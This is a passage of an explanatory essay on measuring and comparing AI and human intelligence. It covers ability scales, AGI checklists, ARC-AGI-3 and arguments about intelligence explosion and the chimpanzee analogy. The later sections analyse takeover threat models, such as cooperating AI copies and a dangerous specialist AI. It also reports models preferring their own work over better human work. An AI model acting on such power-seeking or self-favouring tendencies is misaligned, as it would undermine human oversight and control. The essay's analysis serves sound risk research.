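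Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so testers often set the average ability in their sample to 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary, to 1. If the model is right, testing a different group only shifts and stretches the scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Basing the scale on a sample works reasonably well for people, because one large sample of adults is much like the next, but AI systems change so fast that this year's sample hardly resembles last year's.

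### When equal scores mean different things

Psychologists call the third condition measurement invariance. It holds if a person and a machine of equal ability have the same chance of success on every question.

On a hypothetical test of ten sums and ten mazes, a person might solve three sums and nine mazes while a program solves all ten sums and two mazes, so both score 12 out of 20. If the tester replaced five mazes with sums, and both kept the same success rates, the person would score about 9 and the program 16. The tie depends on the mix of questions, so it is not evidence that the person and the program have the same level of any ability.

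To check for invariance, testers take people and machines with the same total score and compare their results on each question. If the people solve a particular maze far more often than the machines do, the maze isn't measuring the same thing in both groups. Testers can fix a test by dropping a few such questions, but not if most of the questions show gaps like this.

One version of ChatGPT failed about a fifth of school mathematics questions at every level of human difficulty, while people failed more often as the questions got harder. No single value of ability could describe both patterns. Within one family of puzzles, newer models do worse on much the same puzzles as people do, but this does not hold across families. A separate scale for each ability therefore seems more promising than one scale for everything.

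### Rating what a question demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", builds separate scales of this kind (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*). It rates what each question demands, regardless of who answers it, on 18 dimensions that each run from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven are abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are branches of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and its "volume", which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

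In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Volume has its own scale because test-writers can make a question harder just by making it longer. If a question consists of ten easy additions and all ten must be right, someone who gets each one right 95% of the time will get the whole question right only about 60% of the time, even though each addition is still easy.

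The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, following written guidelines with examples at each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings that five people had agreed on. Different judges can evidently apply the guidelines in much the same way, but that doesn't prove the guidelines are right. Zhou and his co-authors say no true set of levels exists to check them against.

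They then tested 15 language models. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was rated higher than this one, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate at each level of this demand. A model's ability is the level at which its curve crosses 50%. Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3.

Llama answered 62% of those questions correctly. If a tester added 500 copies of each level-5 question, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change that ability either, so ADeLe comes close to meeting the first condition. It can also explain why benchmarks seem to contradict each other. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, one model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning"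 and below 15% on another because the second demands much more.

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which ones a model will get wrong. Zhou and his co-authors trained a separate program for each model to make this prediction from the ratings. They took pairs of questions, one that the model had answered correctly and one that it hadn't, and checked how often the program gave the correctly answered question a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 50%. The programs scored about 84% on familiar kinds of question and 75% on benchmarks left out of their training. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also scored 84% on familiar kinds, but only 69% on new benchmarks.

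Microsoft reports "~88% accuracy" for GPT-4o and Llama. This figure seems to be the same pairwise measure, on which the two models scored 88% and 87%, rather than the share of individual predictions that were right.

These results are good evidence for the ratings but weaker evidence for the list of 18 dimensions, because six of the dimensions predicted success almost as accurately as all 18. The prediction programs learned from the ratings and each model's past answers, so their accuracy is only indirect evidence for ability scores such as Llama's 4.3.

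The scales also need extending. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and few questions reached level 5. The researchers estimated abilities near or above 5 by assuming that every model's success rate would fall to zero by level 20. Models from late 2026 are much stronger than o1, so their scores would depend heavily on that assumption unless someone added harder questions. Zhou and his co-authors propose a second set of guidelines for levels 5 to 10.

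*ADELE technical blog* suggests that abilities defined in advance may apply to humans, animals and machines. But the ADELE study tested only language models, and a score of 4.3 doesn't show how many people would do as well.

### Anchoring the levels to the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to supply the missing human reference. They choose everyone alive as the reference group and define a question's level by how many of them would answer it correctly:

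level = −log_B(share of the world's population who would succeed)

The step, B, is the factor by which the share of people who can answer a question falls from one level to the next. With a step of 10, 10% of people can answer a level 1 question, 1% can answer a level 2 question, and 0.1% can answer a level 3 question.

No test has ever sampled everyone alive, so the researchers took results from five sources and asked language models to estimate how the rest of the world would do. The sources included PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and ICAR, a set of free reasoning tests whose takers were mostly students, about three quarters of them in the United States. For example, 19% of the PISA students correctly calculated a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The models had to estimate how likely a randomly chosen person in 2025 would be to do the same, allowing for age,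 schooling, health and forgetting. The reference group includes babies, as Romero and his co-authors acknowledge, so "human level" is easier to reach on this scale than on one for healthy, educated adults.

To check such estimates, the researchers gave five language models the results of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to predict the results of the whole sample. They used data from ICAR and from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. A fair baseline for these predictions is to assume that the whole sample did exactly as well as the subgroup.

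| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, language models | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 12.1 to 16.4 points |
| Average error, doing nothing | 6.8 points | 12.9 points |
| Correlation with true results, language models | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation with true results, doing nothing | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The language models clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, two of the five had slightly smaller errors than doing nothing and three had larger ones, and all five were worse at telling which questions were harder. These are averages, and the results differed greatly between countries. The estimates correlated with the true results at about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but at about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and his co-authors interpret this as evidence that the method gets predictably worse with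 cultural distance. But a scale for the whole world relies most on estimates for places missing from the data, where the method is least reliable.

The check was also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample that the models had to predict, while nobody knows the true figures for the world. For world estimates on TIMSS questions, one model's answers differed from the reference values by 9 points on average, and the other four models' answers by 43 to 45. Whatever the right answers are, the first model's answers must have differed from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average.

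### Steps of unequal size

ADeLe's levels were meant to have a step of roughly 10 on every dimension. Romero and his co-authors tested this by comparing each question's level under the guidelines with its estimated difficulty for the world's population. The steps turned out to be very unequal:

| | Step | Fall in the share who succeed, level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1,000-fold |
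| Attention | 17 | 300-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26-fold |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6-fold |

On these figures, one level of attention equals about six levels of comprehension. A chart of a model's raw ADeLe abilities could show equal scores on both and badly mislead readers about how the model compares with people.

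A step near 1 means people find the higher levels hardly any harder than the lower ones. If a model moves from level 2 to level 4 on spatial reasoning, it overtakes very few additional people. If the step were exactly 1, we could learn nothing from the model's level about where it stands among humans. The guidelines may describe features of a text that don't make it harder for human readers. Romero and his co-authors recommend moving the existing levels down and writing harder questions for the top.

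The slope for understanding other minds was negative, which implies that people do better on questions with higher ratings. A model that improved on this scale would be falling behind people, which makes no sense. The researchers suspect that they had too few examples at levels 3 and 4. They are probably right, but this means the dimension has no usable human scale yet. Most of the other steps are also rough, because each comes from a line fitted to at most five averages.

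One language model rates the questions, and others guess how humans would do on them. Romero and his co-authors argue that this isn't circular, even though the purpose is to measure language models. They point out that we could define a unit of length as the average human foot and then use it to measure people's feet. That is a fair reply to the charge of circularity, but the unit is only accurate if somebody has measured the feet. If the language models underestimate how well people in Indonesia do on a certain kind of question, that error becomes part of the unit, and every AI system will look a little more superhuman on those questions. We could fix this with larger and more varied samples of people, but probably not by adding more language models.

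Even a perfect human anchor would not meet the third condition. We could use it to learn how rare a level is among people, but not whether a model that reaches that level on one set of questions will do as well as the same people on another set.

### A checklist based on human abilities

Another approach is to list the main human abilities and test an AI system on each. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts the abilities measured by human mental tests into a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. A system is scored on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

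| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. But the weights do affect the gap between GPT-5 and a well-educated adult. If storing memories counted for 20 points and the other abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's total would drop to 51.

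A system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next could still score 90, but Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that it should count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average for a similar reason. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Any zero makes the total zero, so GPT-5 would score zero.

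After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on an IQ test. Few people would say he had no general intelligence. However, he could not have trained for a new profession, and an assessment that added up his scores would hide this.

An advantage of fixing the list in advance is that nobody can drop an ability after seeing that a favoured system lacks it, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes. The paper also points out that breadth here means covering the ten areas, and doesn't require a system to carry its skills over to new conditions.

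### Google DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each cognitive faculty separately. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of these at once. Shane Legg, one of the researchers, had earlier proposed measuring intelligence across all computable environments.

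Burnell and his co-authors would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, the system's score would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. This meets the second condition much better than most comparisons do, since the reference group is clearly defined and its members would actually take the tests. So far it is only a plan, and the example profiles describe imaginary systems. They say that good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

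Percentages of this kind are a poor measure of systems beyond the human range. A program that slightly outperformed the best person in the sample and one that was a thousand times better would both score 100%. The percentages also depend on who is in the sample, so a system at the 60th percentile of educated adults would probably rank much higher among everyone alive.

A checklist of faculties can set a standard for "human level" that most people don't meet. Burnell and his co-authors write that a system above the median on all ten faculties could match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. They are positively correlated in people, so the real share is larger, but most of the sample would still fall below the median on at least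 one.

Deciding whether to allow tools is another difficulty. A test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can search the internet, but a test without search may not reflect how the system works in practice. Burnell and his colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give people the same ones. They accept that this makes a model's intelligence depend partly on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

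### What a list of human abilities leaves out

Both lists omit some physical and sensory abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and his colleagues left out six such abilities from the model of human abilities they started with, which covers smell, touch and physical coordination. A system could therefore score 100% without being able to tie a shoelace. DeepMind's list includes controlling a body or robot but doesn't cover touch or smell in any detail.

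A list of abilities based on human tests can also miss those that all healthy people share, such as following a conversation across a noisy room. This is because the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory grew out of correlations between people's test scores, which reflect only how people differ. DeepMind's list should have less of this problem because it also draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients with brain damage, who may have lost an ability that everyone else has.

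These lists also leave out abilities that people lack. Burnell and his co-authors mention measuring distance with laser light (lidar) and producing images directly, and they expect AI systems to develop further abilities that don't fit their list. Hendrycks's checklist also gives no extra credit for exceeding an adult, so an AI system can at best match people on it. A system that multiplied thousand-digit numbers instantly would get the same 10 points for mathematics as one that only just reached the standard.

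In *Just aware enough* (2026), Meertens, Lee and Deroy discuss how to compare systems as different as a swarm of firefighting drones and a program that diagnoses disease from images. They recommend describing each by a profile of abilities, tested in ways that suit its own work, rather than measuring it against human level. A crow and an octopus could have much the same profile if each responds well to the information that matters in its own life. This avoids treating either animal as a failed version of the other, but it can't show which has the broader intelligence, because a narrow system might do perfectly in its own small domain.

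### Learning without instructions

Most of these tests measure what a system can already do, but ARC-AGI-3 tests learning directly. This reflects François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test, which is a set of simple computer games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

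The announcement reported that humans could solve 100% of the games and leading AI systems almost none. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that at least two people beat each game, and that the designers removed or revised games that were too difficult. The 100% figure therefore doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

The AI scores differ because a system loses marks for wasted moves as well as for failing, as The Decoder pointed out. For each level the system finishes, the scoring divides the human baseline number of actions by the system's number and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A system with a score near zero may therefore have finished some levels.

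The AI scores rose very quickly. No leading model reached 1% in March 2026, and a few weeks later ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for the new model under standard conditions and 99.9% under conditions that suited it better.

Under the standard conditions, the model carried only its own written notes from one move to the next. When it could also keep its earlier internal reasoning, much as a human player does, its score rose from 17.5% to 98% with reasoning effort set to "low". As with the pigeons that needed extra pecks, testing the model only under the standard conditions would have badly underestimated what it could do.

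In its better conditions and on its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, so Astra was outperforming the more successful players. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can learn some unfamiliar tasks at least as efficiently as people can. But the comparison counts only what happens during the game, not the enormous amount of material that Astra learned from in training or what the human players had picked up from years of other games. ARC Prize doesn't consider the result proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

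### Unsolved theorems and ordinary work

By the end of 2026, AI systems were doing mathematics that no human had managed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder's December analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. In November, AI made possible a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

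Results like these fall outside the logarithmic scale that Romero and his co-authors proposed. If a tenth as many people succeed at each successive level, a task that only one of the roughly 8 billion people alive can do is at about level 9.9. A task that nobody can do has no level, because zero has no logarithm. A scale based on human success therefore stops working where AI systems are strongest.

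The same systems still fell short at work that skilled people do every day. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

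Epoch's employees are a high standard for comparison. Most people couldn't do these tasks either, so an AI system can fall short of that standard and still be well above the human median.

Epoch's comparison of the models with one another is more worrying for common scales. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on its index of benchmark results, but when people graded their work by hand, Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Fable was 17 points ahead. The work evidently required abilities that the benchmarks hardly measure, perhaps including the judgement to see which findings matter. Some of the gap may come from the choice of tasks or the graders' taste. But if an index can miss a difference this large between two language models, which have much in common, we should trust it less to compare either with a person.

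### Has human-level general intelligence arrived?

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in an essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of skill, as comparing people and AI systems requires. He describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general even though they could barely write a coherent sentence.

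The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that AI systems have human-level intelligence. They said general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike mind, because we don't demand these of one another. We judge other people to be generally intelligent by what they do, and Chen and his colleagues think the same kind of evidence is now enough for AI systems.

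Burnell and his co-authors set a stricter standard. They hold that a system that lags behind humans on even one of the ten faculties clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. Chen's side can reply that most people are also below the median on at least one faculty, and we don't deny them general intelligence. This is a good reply when the weakness is ordinary. If the faculties were unrelated, about 40% of people would be in the bottom 5% on at least one of them. The reply is less convincing for a system that can't store new memories at all, because hardly any healthy adult has that gap.

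Two researchers who helped to popularise the idea of AGI are also unconvinced. Ben Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The proofs of the following months make his first claim hard to defend, and probably his second.

Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human brain and would have read far less than we have, yet would learn and reason much better. People don't meet this standard either, so it can't be what "human-level" means. But Bach is right that a test score doesn't show how much a system had to read to get it. Astra's efficiency on the ARC games weakens the part of his objection that concerns learning on the spot. It doesn't answer his complaint about how much systems read in training, and solving every open problem in mathematics wouldn't by itself answer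 it either.

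## What arguments about AI risk need from these comparisons

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as generally intelligent matters less to arguments about AI risk than one might expect, because general intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be dangerous. But these arguments still rely on comparisons between minds for at least four purposes, each of which needs different evidence.

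| Use of the comparison | Kind of claim | What would establish it | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prove that broad intelligence is possible | An order | One physical system that learns many kinds of task | People, and now some AI systems |
| Skill in one field brings skill in others | A cause | AI systems that improve at subjects left out of their training | Correlations between models' scores, which shared training could explain |
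| There is much room above human level | A size | Estimates of the best possible performance on each task | Large leads in Go and parts of mathematics, almost no room in some other tasks |
| AI could stand to people as people stand to chimpanzees | An extension | A known cause of the human lead that could operate again in machines | One past case with a disputed cause |

### People as proof that it can be done

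One example is enough to show that a physical system can have broad intelligence, and people are that example. Evolution produced us without foresight, so it is hard to argue that engineers could never produce something similar. But we can't infer from this how long they would need. Evolution took billions of years and may have depended on luck. Our existence doesn't rule that out, because on planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence, nobody would be there to notice.

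François Chollet disputed even the claim that people have general intelligence. In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, he argued that every intelligent system is specialised, the octopus in being an octopus and the human in being human. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he helped to found. He compares several ways of predicting coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. Laplace's formula, which learns from the tosses so far, does about as well on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time after a couple of hundred tosses, and much better on one that lands heads 7% of the time. If the coin repeats the pattern heads, tails, tails, the formula settles on a one-third chance of heads and never improves, while a person spots the pattern and can predict nearly every toss.

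None of these predictors beats another in every case. The fixed rule does best on the early tosses of the coin that suits it, and a person judging by eye might estimate a probability of 73% less accurately than the formula does. But the more general predictors do only slightly worse in such cases and much better elsewhere, so only a strange weighting of the cases would reverse their order. The same is true of people and octopuses on the problems that either is likely to meet.

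### Does skill in one field bring skill in others?

Someone who infers that an AI system will soon be good at politics because it excels at mathematics is assuming that the two abilities have a common cause. Stuart Armstrong questioned this assumption in 2014, in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He thought the concept of general intelligence might be too simple, because it reduces a system's many abilities to "it's intelligent". AI researchers had thought in these terms since the 1950s, but instead of a generally intelligent system they had produced a chess champion, a quiz champion and cars that could do little besides drive.

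Armstrong illustrated the alternative with three abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. He defined a system's power as the three scores multiplied together, so that a serious weakness anywhere is costly. He then supposed that the following systems take equal effort to build:

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

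Anyone who wanted the most power for their effort would build the specialist. Joining two specialists might not help either. Armstrong imagines a social specialist and a spatial specialist combining badly. Their joint scores are 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. If they combined perfectly, the scores would be 100, 100 and 5, and the power would be 50,000. The conclusion therefore depends on how hard it is to combine abilities, and Armstrong made up the figures for that.

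Wei Dai, a commenter, asked why evolution hadn't filled every niche with specialists if they were so efficient. People can become chemical engineers or programmers, although nothing in their ancestry prepared them for either job. Armstrong granted that a little understanding and planning helps a lot, but wasn't sure that more would add much. He suggested that the most dangerous AI might have the bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one field.

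Since then, companies have had great success with language models, which have a broad range of abilities. This counts against Armstrong's doubt, but less than it seems to, because shared training data could explain why those abilities improve together. A better test would be to leave a subject out of the training data and see whether the model still improved at it.

### How much room is there above people?

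In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 essay published by AI Impacts, Katja Grace divides tasks by how much better than people anything could be at them. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. Forks are already about as good as they can get, and chaos in the atmosphere probably limits the accuracy of weather forecasts, however clever the forecaster. So no machine could "far surpass" people in every intellectual activity, if that phrase is taken literally. There is far more room for improvement in tasks that people do by clumsy methods, such as arithmetic with large numbers, and in tasks slowed mainly by thinking time.

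Chess is one of the few activities for which anyone has estimated the best possible performance. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), uses Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them. An early beginner is rated about 300. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest of any human, and perfect play might earn about 3600. If so, most of the distance from beginner to perfect play lies within the human range, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's drawing of the village idiot and Einstein would lead us to expect.

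But a gap that is small on a scale can still decide nearly every contest. A player rated 718 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1.6 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. Where an AI system and a person compete directly, as they might in hacking or trading, it may matter little how far the AI is from the best possible performance, as long as it is better than the person.

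Chollet had a different reason to doubt that there was much room above human intelligence. If the brain determined what a mind could achieve, he argued, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that people all have nearly the same mental machinery. If a new ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so evolution would hardly ever favour it. The most gifted person is therefore a poor guide to what a different design could do. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself Go in three days without studying human games, and far surpassed the best players. No human who had to work out the strategy of Go alone could have beaten the masters.

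AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general rule that the best humans mark the limit of ability. It is weaker evidence about science, because a Go program can play itself any number of times and every game gives a clear result. AI Impacts expects faster thinking to help less in medicine, where researchers have to wait for patients to respond. Waiting is less of a problem in mathematics, and the AI proofs of 2026 show that it is possible to go beyond what any person had managed there.

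*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) says that machines and people would be level overall only if, for every activity in which machines beat people, there were another in which people beat machines. According to the paper, machines could almost certainly do better than this, if they can have general intelligence at all. Even such a balance would not be very reassuring if machines were better at designing weapons and people were better at minor tasks such as tying shoelaces.

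### The chimpanzee analogy

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky uses chimpanzees mainly to test other people's arguments. Chollet says that any mind is limited by its environment. Yudkowsky answers that a chimpanzee's mind is too, and that this didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. Chollet also says that a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky asks why this doesn't prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. That conclusion would be false, since people have walked on the Moon and even the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket.

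This is a fair use of the analogy, since one counterexample refutes a general rule. It requires only that people are well ahead of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky says he is judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion, and even if those arguments fail, that doesn't make an explosion likely.

Other writers use the analogy as a forecast, as Bostrom did with the fate of gorillas. The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that the underlying pattern, in which smarter animals control less smart ones, has a sample size of one. Leopards still kill chimpanzees, for example. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Grace makes the same point about elephants and gnats. If greater intelligence reliably brought control,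 we should see this in many pairs of species, but we see it only in pairs that include humans.

The post suggests that being smarter brings control only to a species that has crossed some threshold. This fits the evidence from animals better, but we then need a reason to expect another threshold above us. Commenters disagree even about what threshold we crossed, suggesting weapons, stored food or knowledge passed down the generations. One proposes that the next could be the ability to live indefinitely and copy oneself, which AI systems might have and people do not.

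A species can acquire language only once, and Vinding extends this point to science and cumulative technology. A future AI could improve our theory of evolution, but it couldn't repeat the step from no theory to a good one. For the same reason, he doubts that AI will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas we can.

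Vinding is probably right that we could understand a superior mind in outline, but we could still lose to it. Anyone who knows the rules of chess understands what a chess program is trying to do, and will still lose to it. His other point depends partly on which abilities we list when we decide whether a future advance is a step from nothing to something. Language looks like such a step, while faster science looks like more of the same. But copying an expert mind in an afternoon would also be such a step, since no human can do it.

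Carlsmith also mentions that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people decide how to build AI systems and whether to use them. We can't infer from the analogy how well people will make those decisions.

### Culture and the capacity for it

Knowing what caused the human lead would help us judge whether it could happen again. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, that intelligence is not the most important part of the explanation. One of his examples is the British explorer Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which was similar to Burke's in Australia. Franklin and 128 officers and crew died after ice trapped them off King William Island.

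In his review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, Collins (2016) describes evidence that chimpanzees match or beat people at some mental tasks. In the game of matching pennies, where each player tries to be unpredictable, chimpanzees reach the best strategy faster than people do. Collins signals doubt about the claim that people have no advantage in raw brain power. The evidence from memory tests is weaker than it first looked, because people caught up with the chimpanzee Ayumu after practising.

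Evidence about human groups is stronger. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that inventions mostly recombine ideas already in circulation, which would explain why several people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection. They also cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, which found that counties with more people produced more patents per person, and that people with the same surname patented more when they lived in more diverse counties. To check whether inventive people had just moved to such places, the researchers looked at immigration that depended on accidents such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways.

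Because these comparisons are between people, whose brains are much alike, they can show that culture makes an enormous difference, but not that differences in brains between species matter little. Chimpanzees in zoos and laboratories have been surrounded by human culture for generations, and none has learned algebra. Human achievements need both the brain and the culture, so asking which accounts for most of the gap is a bit like asking whether a rectangle's area depends more on its length or its width.

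An example in Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet supports Henrich's view better than Yudkowsky's own. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't recognise that it could cool a house, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature. Yudkowsky uses this to illustrate how a much smarter mind could find solutions we wouldn't recognise. But people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as we do, and lacked only five centuries of other people's discoveries.

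Those who favour individual intelligence can reply that the capacity for culture itself needs explaining. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that our ancestors gained some 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and that natural selection favoured these because they helped with learning from others and teaching, rather than with solving problems on one's own. Some researchers suspect that cooperation came first. Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species* describes an experiment in which two toddlers, or two chimpanzees, must pull a rope together to get a treat.

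If Henrich and Muthukrishna are right, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A brain that can learn almost anything other people know can learn many kinds of task, and that is most of what general intelligence means. But the cultural explanation does undermine the idea that a slightly better brain would be vastly more powerful by itself, so we shouldn't expect a machine slightly cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society. Grace points out that a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. The first atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann's help.

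But AI systems don't have to start in the Stone Age, because they learn from what people have written. Grace's best guess is that they will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She thinks their power would then depend heavily on what society lets them do, such as own property or hold important jobs. The cultural explanation is therefore a good reason to doubt that one machine will suddenly take over, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the risk from millions of cooperating copies.

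### An intelligence explosion without a scale of intelligence

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need the single scale of intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject, because it relies only on skill at designing machines. That skill could keep growing whether or not anything called general intelligence grew with it. For the growth to matter outside machine design, the systems must also improve at other important abilities, such as designing weapons, or be able to build other systems that have those abilities. Yudkowsky feared a gap between people and machines, and he wrote that we can "call it what you like" if we would rather not name it after intelligence.

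This version of the argument still needs evidence about how quickly the gains shrink. If each generation is 10% better at AI research than the last, the 49th improvement makes the total improvement more than a hundredfold. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Both cases involve a feedback loop, so showing that AI helps to improve AI isn't enough to support the argument.

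The speed of each cycle matters as well. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats how long each cycle takes as a crucial and neglected quantity. It also finds that growth towards infinity by a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models would suggest, though growth can still be faster than exponential without it. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that researchers who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for their experiments, and so might speed up AI progress only fiftyfold, which would still fit a year's progress into about a week.

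"Ten per cent better at AI research" needs a unit too, and growth that looks steady in one unit can look like it is slowing in another. But researchers could measure how much computing power a new method saves in reaching a fixed test score, or how many months a project takes.

### What arguments lose by naming abilities

Someone worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in software, which testers can check directly without an overall comparison between AI systems and people. The system doesn't need to plan a campaign or choose a target if a criminal does that for it. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* made this point about narrow tools, which become much like Armstrong's dangerous specialist when a person supplies the general intelligence they lack.

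Naming an ability also makes it clearer what to compare it with. An AI system that is far more persuasive than any politician today may have less influence than we expect if its opponents use persuasive AI systems too. Grace argues that the right comparison is with a person using the best available tools, which keep improving. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) discusses an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who divide intelligence into capability and power. A system that writes superb code is capable, but its power depends on what the code is allowed to control.

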